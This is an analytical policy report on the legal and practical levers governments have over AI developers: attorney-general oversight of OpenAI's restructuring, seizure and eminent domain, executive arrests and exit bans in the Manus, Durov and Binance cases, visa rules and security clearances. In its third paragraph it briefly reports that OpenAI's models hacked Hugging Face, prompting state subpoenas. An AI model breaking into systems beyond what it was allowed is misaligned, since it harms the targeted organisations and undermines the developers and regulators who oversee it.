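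OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan to restructure its for-profit business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the original plan would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In October 2025, after reviewing the restructuring for more than a year, Delaware said it did not object to a revised plan. The revised plan lets the nonprofit appoint and remove the new company's directors and lets the nonprofit's safety committee stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI also committed to staying in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which makes it easier for the state's courts to exercise authority over the company.

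The agreement may give the nonprofit less independence than it appears to, because almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, notes that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the required second independent director about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the company, so it would be surprising if a safety committee stopped an important release.

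Investigations give the attorneys general further leverage. In June 2026, 42 of them were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, California served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware has done the same (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A subpoena doesn't stop a company's work, but the findings could support a lawsuit that stops it.

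No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general have less power over its structure. Delaware's attorney general can still ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its powers, but a judge would be very reluctant to dissolve a working company worth nearly a trillion dollars. A president can't order state officials to bring such a case, so the national government can use these powers only when the states agree with it.

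### Seizure by the executive

Federal agents can enter a developer's offices and data centers with a search warrant. A judge can sign one within hours if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and agents usually have 14 days to use it. They can copy data or carry away computers. When the FBI shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in January 2012, agents copied some of the data from its rented servers in Virginia and left the machines behind. More than 1,100 servers sat idle, at a cost the hosting company put at $9,000 a day. A warrant can stop a business in this way, but it lets agents hold property as evidence, not run the company.

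Eminent domain lets the government take property permanently for public use if it pays fair compensation. Ownership passes as soon as federal lawyers file a declaration in court and deposit the estimated price, although the judge decides when the owner must leave. Congress must first have authorized the purchase and the money for it. At its May 2026 valuation, Anthropic would cost about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. A single data center would cost far less. In principle, the government can also take intangible property. In 1982 California's highest court ruled that Oakland could try to take the Raiders football team by eminent domain, though the city eventually lost.

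The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition equipment and materials. Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953 and later removed it from the act. The remaining powers let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Military Selective Service Act still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. That law covers "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that an AI model is either.

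A president has weak legal authority to seize a company without a statute. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not used them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. By the time of the ruling, the government had held the mills for 55 days, and a seizure of that length might give it enough time to copy an AI developer's weights or end a training run.

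Partly because of these obstacles, The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control in stages, through compulsory reporting, conditions on new models and classified work. It expects Washington to consider a takeover only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs, and notes that the resulting questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property would take a long time to settle. The government could also gain influence without a seizure by buying part of a developer, as it did with the chipmaker Intel.

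### Whether anyone could run a seized developer

Truman's seizure hardly affected steel production, because the mills' managers stayed on at the government's request. Officials had a harder time with Montgomery Ward, a retailer the government seized twice in 1944 during a labor dispute. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to cooperate, and two soldiers carried him out of his office. The army could occupy the stores but had to run them against the wishes of the company's leaders.

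An AI developer would be harder to run than a store, since much of what makes it work is not in the building.

| Asset | Whether officials can take it by force | What they need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chips | Yes | Administrator accounts, technicians, electricity |
| Model weights | Yes, if they find a copy | Decryption keys and the software that runs the model |
| Rented computing | Through the cloud company | Engineers who know how the developer set it up |
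| Research methods | Only the written part | Researchers who explain the rest |
| Staff | No | Pay, persuasion or shared goals |

Credentials are the easiest of these needs to meet. A cloud company can reset access to an account it hosts, and a judge can order employees to hand over the company's keys. A corporation cannot withhold records by claiming that they might incriminate it, although courts disagree about whether they can compel a person to reveal a memorized password. Labor is harder to secure because the Constitution bans forced labor and judges do not order employees to keep working for an employer they want to leave.

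jhallard, who used to work at a leading developer, argues that seizure would destroy most of what the government wanted. In an invented scenario, officials force Anthropic to remove some of its model's refusals. Employees respond by working shorter hours and writing more defensive paperwork. Three or four crucial people resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. California doesn't enforce agreements that ban employees from joining a competitor, so they can go straight to a rival. Investors then lose confidence, and by the time the government has full control, the company has fallen behind. A copy of the best model would not help for long, because in jhallard's estimate it would lose its lead within a quarter.

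The scenario is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. jhallard's best real example is Meta, which hired top researchers from rivals at enormous cost and had still not caught up by early 2026. That suggests that a successful team is hard to assemble, but it is weaker evidence of how an existing team would behave under new owners. Some employees might stay for the money, out of patriotism, or because they thought the government should be in charge. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger in China, where a nationalized developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to computing power.

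A government that only wants to stop a developer can accept all this damage. To end a training run, officials need control of the power supply or the administrator accounts, and they can do it even if every researcher resigns. To keep using the current model, they would need a modest number of engineers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Claude to their own customers, so some of their staff would probably know enough to run it. Only a government that wanted to build the next model would need most of the original team.

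Stopping a developer still takes more than occupying its buildings. Copies of the weights may exist in several clouds, and the researchers could start again elsewhere. Someone also has to protect the weights after the security staff leave, or a foreign intelligence service might take them. A receiver could reduce this risk by halting research but continuing to pay the guards and security engineers.

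jhallard also accepts that the staff's bargaining power may not last. If AI takes over most of the research, a developer might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers, and governments have long experience of controlling executives. A patient government might then find a takeover much easier than it would be now.

### When either side disobeys

A developer can ask courts for emergency orders, just as the government can. In the steel case, a trial judge ruled for the companies 22 days after the seizure, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court decided. Judge Lin suspended one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic after 27 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges generally may not give relief to people who haven't sued, but that limit matters little to a developer that sues. Judges' reluctance to second-guess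 claims about national security is a bigger obstacle.

If a developer ignores a court order, the US Marshals Service can enforce it. Marshals can enter a building, remove people and bring in other police. A private company has no lawful way to resist them.

Courts have much less force to use against the government than against a company, because the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo found that federal judges often threatened agencies with contempt, but that higher courts nearly always overturned any fines or jail terms. Officials usually obeyed anyway, partly because a contempt finding was shameful. That habit is now under strain. In April 2025 Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold Trump administration officials in criminal contempt, after planes carried migrants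 to El Salvador despite his order to turn back. Appeals judges twice halted the inquiry that year.

A court ruling against the government is most effective when the government depends on a private company to carry out the blocked measure. If a judge cancels an order to freeze a developer's accounts, the bank can release the money whether or not the Treasury agrees. But if soldiers already occupy the data center, the ruling works only if the president orders them to leave. Truman complied when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and gave them up the same day.

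## Arrest, exit bans and pressure on executives

A government can also pressure the people who run a developer. A chief executive can sign agreements, give orders to staff and disclose secrets, so a threat to one person can change what the whole company does.

Executives usually fear prison more than a fine on their company. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, and the company can pay its executives' lawyers, but executives must serve prison sentences themselves. An exit ban, which stops someone from leaving the country, is milder but can still separate a person from home and family for months.

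### Punishing, bargaining and removing

Officials may want to punish an executive for something already done, extract a concession from the company, or remove its leader.

| Aim | What officials need | What ends the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | Proof of an offense, if the courts are independent | The end of the sentence, or a pardon |
| Extract a concession | An executive who can deliver it and believes that giving in will help | The concession |
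| Remove a leader | A successor who will act differently | The leader's departure |

The American case against Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, achieved all three. In November 2023 Zhao pleaded guilty to breaking an anti-money-laundering law and resigned. Binance admitted violating sanctions, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted outside monitors. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, but a judge made him stay in the United States until his sentencing, and he then spent four months in custody. Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

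When officials want a concession, the reserve time, R, is how long the executive will hold out. Nobody can calculate this in advance, as they can calculate how long a diesel supply will last. When officials instead want to remove a leader, the replacement time, S, is how long the board takes to appoint a successor, which may be a day.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, software that can browse the web and write reports on its own. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By then, an investment by the American firm Benchmark had already led to a US Treasury inquiry, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

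Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese officials began investigating soon after the announcement. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where they were based. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. This account comes from a Financial Times story based on three unnamed people, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

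On April 27 the agency banned Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Dylan Loh, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), thought Beijing wanted to signal that it would stop talent, data and capital from leaking abroad.

Meta complied, and from early June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders were then seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus said it would become independent again. The same week, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel ban and had told Manus it could operate normally once the separation was complete, according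 to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*.

Tencent and other investors bought Meta's stake. By September Manus was running independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on September 28, so his exit ban had lasted roughly five to seven months. In October the company raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the limits on both men had ended and that Chinese investors now dominated the ownership. In December Manus still had more than a hundred employees in Singapore, with Xiao as chief executive.

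The exit bans look like a bargaining tool, since they came before the government's order and reportedly ended as the companies carried it out. But they may not have been decisive. Meta owned Manus by then, so Xiao could not reverse the sale alone. Meta also had its own reason to avoid a fight, because advertisers in China had supplied about 11 percent of its revenue in 2024. The case is better evidence that moving a company abroad doesn't protect founders who go back when officials summon them.

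### Travel limits on other Chinese researchers

Chinese exit rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who break export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". The government can also bar citizens who do something illegal abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials can define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily.

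How officials treat particular researchers is less certain. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. Two of its sources said officials had already told several people about the family rule, according to Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The rule is not a total ban, and 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, notes that it may not apply to every restricted researcher's family.

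Newspapers in several languages have repeated these claims, but all rely on Bloomberg and its unnamed sources. The claims are still plausible, because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, and The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A travel approval system also gives officials leverage without an arrest, because a researcher who wants to attend a conference next year has a reason to cooperate now.

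### Pavel Durov and Telegram

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, on August 24, 2024, when his private jet landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Durov is a French citizen but lived in Dubai. Prosecutors had opened a formal investigation in July, partly because Telegram rarely answered police requests for information about suspects.

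Four days after the arrest, judges placed him under formal investigation, the closest French equivalent to a criminal charge. The suspected offenses included refusing to give information to the authorities and complicity in drug trafficking, fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse images. The most serious, complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions by an organized group, carries up to 10 years in prison. The judges released him on the condition that he post bail of €5 million, report to the police twice a week and stay in France.

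Telegram soon changed some of its policies. In early September it removed a feature for finding nearby strangers, which scammers had used. On September 23 Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its published policy had previously covered only terrorism suspects. In December Telegram joined a British program for detecting known child abuse images, after years of refusing.

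Durov denied that much had changed. He wrote in October 2024 that Telegram had been able to disclose such data in most countries since 2018, and had already met thousands of requests from India that year. He attributed a rise in Europe to officials finally using the contact channel that European Union law requires. That does not explain the rise in the United States, where Telegram met 14 requests in the first nine months of 2024 and nearly 900 in the last three. American police may have sent more requests because they had read about the new policy, but the policy would still have caused the increase.

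The arrest therefore probably caused much of the change, or at least hastened it. Telegram was under other pressure too, since South Korean police opened their own investigation in early September. But it had resisted most governments for a decade and gave way within a month of its founder's arrest.

The French judges let Durov travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted the remaining travel limits that November, almost 15 months after the arrest. The case is still open. In July 2026 he answered questions in Paris for more than six hours, and his lawyers said investigators had produced no evidence for the accusations, according to Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026). It was the fourth time he had been questioned, and his lawyers had filed complaints with French and European courts, according to Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более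 шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*.

### What American law allows

Building superhuman AI is not a crime in the United States, so prosecutors would have to charge an executive with something else. They would most likely use export control or sanctions laws, since both carry up to 20 years in prison. They must prove that the executive acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. An "is informed" letter makes this much easier to prove. After Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, any executive who deliberately left Fable 5 available to foreigners would have personally risked prosecution.

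A judge can sign an arrest warrant within hours. After the arrest, the executive normally appears before a judge within about two days, and prosecutors can ask for up to three working days to prepare for a detention hearing. The judge can detain the defendant only if no release conditions would reasonably ensure the defendant's return to court and other people's safety. A wealthy first offender would usually get bail, but the conditions can include giving up passports, wearing an ankle monitor and avoiding named colleagues. A ban on contact with other executives could keep a chief executive from running the company before any trial.

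Officials have fewer options if they cannot show a crime. Judges can order the arrest of an important witness who would probably ignore a subpoena, but must release the witness if recorded testimony would be enough. The State Department can revoke an American's passport if the person's activities abroad seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1981, in the case of a former CIA officer who had exposed agents. Officials have also kept foreigners from leaving. From 1950 to 1955 they stopped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, from returning to China, where he later built up the country's missile program.

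An executive can also challenge the motive for a prosecution. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, said prosecutors had charged him with insider trading because he had refused to help the NSA collect customers' data. A jury convicted him in 2007, and nobody has proved his claim. Grand juries, panels of citizens who must approve most serious federal charges, offer some protection. In late 2025, after Trump had publicly demanded charges against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, a judge threw out the first indictment and grand juries twice refused to approve another.

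Informal statements about criminal charges can affect who leads a company. *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a New York Times report, says that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. According to the report, the board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him days later at Trump's urging. Vice President JD Vance had reportedly worked to secure two assurances that the board needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat, and that he did not face criminal charges. If such assurances can help bring a leader back, an administration could keep one out by withholding them.

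Congress can also pressure executives. Huang agreed to an interview after House Republicans threatened a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026). Lawmakers got little from the interview. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that he repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall.

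### Onset delay in three countries

The three countries differ less in how fast officials can detain someone than in what they must prepare beforehand.

| | China | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the person from leaving | Officials, without a judge | Police for up to four days in organized crime cases, then judges | Judges, or police briefly after an arrest |
| Preparation | Possibly none | Weeks to months of investigation | Often a year or more of investigation |
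| D, once officials are ready and the person is within reach | Hours | Hours | Hours to days |
| Time until a judge reviews the measure | No guaranteed review | Days | Usually about two days |
| Example | Five to seven months for Manus's founders | Almost 15 months for Durov | About ten months for Zhao, including his sentence |

A threat can work sooner than an arrest, as it did with Anthropic in June.

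### Where the pressure fails

Officials can detain an executive only if they can reach them. France had to wait for Durov to fly in, and China had to get Manus's founders to come to Beijing. A government can ask another country to extradite someone, but this is slow and may fail. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request in December 2018. She fought extradition for nearly three years, then went home to China under a deal with prosecutors. An executive who settles in a country that has no extradition treaty with the government is safer still, but the company's data centers are much harder to move abroad.

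The executive must also have the authority to deliver what officials want. One person dominated Telegram, but Anthropic's co-founders share power with an independent trust. If officials arrested its chief executive, the board could take away his authority the same day and ignore what he signed in custody. But the board could not undo the disclosure of a password or a research secret.

Staff can refuse to accept a new chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Employees could not free a jailed chief executive, but they could refuse to work for a successor the government had chosen. This protection would weaken if AI took over most of their work.

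Companies can also manage without their leaders for some time. Binance and Huawei kept operating, and Telegram made its first annual profit in 2024, while Durov was confined to France. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, ran the company during Jensen Huang's absence, though *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares jumped 33 percent when he returned. Arresting a developer's chief executive would not stop a training run under way, because the chips would keep working until someone with administrator access switched them off.

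## Immigration status and security clearances of staff

Officials can deprive a developer of staff without arresting anyone. Many AI researchers need the government's permission to live and work in the United States, and a smaller number need security clearances to handle classified information.

### How many researchers are foreign

No public figure shows how many employees of the leading American developers are foreign citizens, but three sources come fairly close. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that has since closed, estimated the nationality of researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference from where they earned their first degrees. The National Science Foundation counts researchers by birthplace. A staff list for Meta's new superintelligence team circulated online in July 2025, though Meta never confirmed it. *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal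 Register, 2025) gives a fourth figure, for a much wider group.

| Share | Who it covers | What "foreign" means |
|---|---|---|
| 63 percent (38 percent from China) | Conference authors at American institutions, 2022 | First degree from a university outside the United States |
| More than half | Computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates, 2021 | Born abroad, including people who are now citizens |
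| About half | 44 people on the Meta list, 2025 | From China |
| 26.1 percent | All computer and mathematical workers, 2019 | Apparently born abroad |

The first row is the best guide to research staff, but it overstates the government's power over them because some of these people have become citizens and others have green cards, which let them stay permanently and work for anyone. Export law also generally treats green card holders like citizens.

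A rule against foreign staff can disrupt a whole company because researchers work in teams. If a rule bars a share p of the staff, spread at random, the chance that a team of n people loses at least one member is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 30 percent of staff are barred, 94 percent of eight-person teams lose at least one member. If 10 percent are barred, 57 percent of those teams do. The remaining staff must also keep the restricted work out of shared code and meetings. The June 2026 order created this problem for Anthropic by barring its foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

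### Visas and the employer

| Status | Who uses it | How long it lasts | Tie to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional practical training | Foreign graduates of American universities | One year, plus two in science and engineering | Can change jobs, with a limit on days out of work |
| H-1B | Graduates in specialised jobs | Three years, usually renewable to six | A new employer must file its own petition |
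| O-1 | People of "extraordinary ability" | Up to three years, then usually a year at a time | A new employer must file its own petition |
| TN | Canadian and Mexican professionals | Up to three years, renewable | A new employer needs new approval |
| Green card | Permanent residents | Indefinitely | None |

An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Researchers born in India or China can remain in this position for many years because Congress limits green cards for each country of birth.

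Congress caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, and the government allocates the visas by lottery. A rule from December 2025 improves the odds for highly paid workers, according to Akin's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). That should help AI developers, which pay very well.

Refusing renewals is a slow way to hurt a developer. Suppose a company has 300 H-1B employees whose three-year terms end at evenly spaced dates. If officials refused every renewal, the company would lose about eight people a month and would still have 100 of them after two years. Delaying decisions would do even less harm, because an employee whose renewal is pending can usually keep working for up to 240 days past the end of the term.

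Revocation is faster. The immigration agency must normally give an employer 30 days to respond before revoking an H-1B petition, but the State Department can revoke the visa itself in a day, and courts seldom review its reasons. A visa only allows its holder to seek entry to the country, so a worker who loses one doesn't have to stop work at once, but the government can then start deportation proceedings. In spring 2025 officials abruptly cancelled the records that allowed thousands of foreign students and recent graduates to stay. Judges in dozens of cases ordered the records restored, and the government reversed the cancellations within weeks.

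The president can also suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to the country. The Supreme Court read this power broadly in 2018, when it upheld Trump's ban on travellers from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim. An entry ban affects a researcher who is already in the United States only if that person leaves and tries to return.

### The $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions

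On September 19, 2025, Trump used his power over entry to the country to require a $100,000 payment with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad. The requirement took effect about a day and a half later. Microsoft and Amazon urged travelling staff to hurry back. The White House then explained that current visa holders were exempt. The National Law Review lists other exemptions, including extensions, moves between employers and changes of status inside the country.

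A rich developer could easily pay the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. Hiring 500 people from abroad would cost $50 million in fees, less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The fee seems to have hurt companies that depend on cheaper labor much more. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports a 92 percent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms.

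The exceptions to the H-1B fee give officials more leverage over a developer than the fee itself does. Trump's proclamation lets the Homeland Security Secretary exempt one person, everyone at a company, or a whole industry if doing so is in the national interest, so a secretary could exempt every leading developer except one. Officials could also investigate a single company's hiring. A separate order in September 2026 called for more scrutiny of employers of foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

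Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, finding "an express statutory grant of authority to the President" (Fortune, 2025). On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin voided it in a case brought by 20 US states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He considered the payment a tax rather than an immigration restriction, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In July, an appeals court refused to pause his ruling, which put the ruling back into force nationwide, according to Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm.

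A third judge, Haywood Gilliam, blocked the fee on September 30 because the agencies had skipped the required rule-making procedure. The government is not currently collecting the fee, although Trump has extended it to September 21, 2027, and appeals continue (Ramesh (2026), in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). Justice Action Center, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side, acknowledges that Gilliam left the proclamation in place. The agencies could therefore try again after inviting public comment.

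Homeland Security is already using that procedure to propose a permanent fee. USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026) puts the proposed fee at $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual cap. That would include petitions for foreign graduates of American universities, a group that developers recruit heavily and that the 2025 fee largely spared.

### Who grants a security clearance

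A security clearance is an agency's decision that a person may see classified information. For most private contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the person and makes the decision. Investigators look at debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal records. A Top Secret clearance commonly takes more than six months. Employees cannot apply on their own, and foreign citizens are generally ineligible. The company also needs a clearance, which usually requires its senior managers to hold clearances.

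Developers need cleared staff to install and maintain models on classified networks, and for some tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They don't need cleared staff to train models or serve ordinary customers.

An agency that has doubts about an employee can suspend that person's security clearance the same day. The employee must stop classified work immediately but may wait months for written reasons and a chance to answer them. A full appeal can take more than a year.

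The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* is the reason courts rarely intervene in clearance decisions. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in a job that required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because of his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him. He appealed to a federal employment board. The Court ruled, five to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not second-guess its judgment of Egan. The majority reasoned that predicting whether someone will betray secrets is a task for the executive branch, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. The ruling left more room for claims that an agency violated the Constitution, and lower courts disagree about how much.

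### SentinelOne and the law firms

On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. He was angry with one of its executives, Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 and rejected Trump's claims of election fraud. Trump also revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of him.

SentinelOne said that fewer than 10 of its roughly 2,800 employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. It promised to cooperate with the review and did not sue. Krebs resigned a week after the order, saying he wanted to fight the matter himself. The suspension barely affected the company's work, but it helped separate the company from an executive the president disliked.

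Law firms that received similar orders did better in court. In March and April 2025, Trump targeted Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, mostly because of their past clients, cases or lawyers. The orders suspended clearances, restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. All four sued, and a different judge ruled each order unconstitutional, 57 to 79 days after Trump signed it. The government appealed.

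Howell, the judge who later upheld the H-1B fee, decided the first case. In her view, *Egan* protects an agency's judgment about a particular person, and Trump had made no such judgment about the lawyers at Perkins Coie. He had suspended everyone's clearance to punish the firm. SentinelOne could have made the same argument. In December 2025 another judge blocked the revocation of one lawyer's clearance because the government had given him no individual review. The argument would be harder to make if officials reviewed a developer's employees one at a time and gave each a plausible reason.

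Other firms settled before a judge ruled on their cases. Trump withdrew an order against Paul Weiss after a week, when the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Eight more firms made deals, and the promises came to nearly $1 billion. These firms gave in to the threat, even though every trial court that ruled on the orders ruled against them.

### Proposals to vet developers' staff

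Clearances give the government little power over developers today because so few of their staff need them. That would change if the government required vetting for everyone who works on the most capable models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that keeping model weights and research secrets from foreign spies would eventually require intense vetting and clearances for researchers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much milder, and told agencies to help developers guard against insider threats and hackers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the security of leading developers is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left to private business decisions.

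Insiders do pose a risk to AI developers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A background check at hiring might not have caught him, because he joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files in 2022. Closer monitoring of what staff copied would probably have helped more.

Requiring full clearances would give officials great power over a developer. If 1,000 researchers needed clearances to train models, an agency could halt the work in a day by suspending the clearances, and *Egan* would make each suspension hard to challenge. Researchers without American citizenship would generally have to leave the project even if nobody suspected them of anything.

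Congress chose a narrower system than security clearances for laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. The FBI checks each worker against a list of grounds for exclusion, such as a serious criminal conviction or citizenship of a country the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism. Officials have much less discretion under this fixed list than under the clearance rules. A similar list for AI would make it harder for the government to punish a company through security vetting, but a spy with a clean record could pass the check.

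### How soon staff restrictions bite

| Measure | D | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or entry ban on new hires | One or two days | Long, since current staff remain | About ten months for the 2025 fee |
| Refusing visa renewals | Months to three years, as each term ends | Close to zero for each person | Months to hire or train a replacement |
| Revoking a person's permission to stay | Days to months | Close to zero | Weeks if a judge acts quickly |
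| Suspending clearances | Hours to days | Zero for classified work | Two to three months for the law firms, longer to clear new staff |

These times apply to individual jobs, and a developer can usually cover for a few missing people. It can also move someone who loses a visa to an office in London or Toronto, if export rules allow the person to continue the same work. Losing a handful of researchers with rare skills would do more damage, at least until AI can replace them. Of the measures in the table, only suspending clearances can stop a project within days, and at present that applies only to classified projects.

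The government also loses talent when it uses these powers. Cleared engineers at a developer often maintain the government's own systems. Visa restrictions can send researchers to other countries, and BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the large H-1B users expanding in India. China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025, days after the US$100,000 H-1B fee took effect.

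There is little sign so far that top researchers are leaving in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. However, nearly all of that period came before the fee, and people already settled in the United States are probably less easily deterred than students choosing where to begin a career.

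## What using these powers costs the government, and whether a developer could leave

Most measures against a developer also hurt the government, or people whose support it needs. A government can therefore hold a power for years without using it. It may also back down if the developer can make a credible threat in return, most obviously to leave the country.

### Taxes, investment and share prices

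The US Treasury would lose little corporate tax if it shut down a leading developer. Anthropic's operating margin implies a profit of about $1.85 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the 21 percent federal tax would be about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly 0.03 percent of federal revenue. The actual tax is probably lower, because companies can deduct past losses and write off new equipment immediately. OpenAI, which loses money, should owe almost nothing. Local governments have more to lose. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them.

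AI investment is large, but it has added little to US output. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that five large technology companies will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the spending had raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, assuming that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found a similar gap between spending and growth in 2025. On Furman's estimate, losing a developer that accounted for a quarter of the extra spending would lower output by less than 0.1 percent, even if nobody took over its share.

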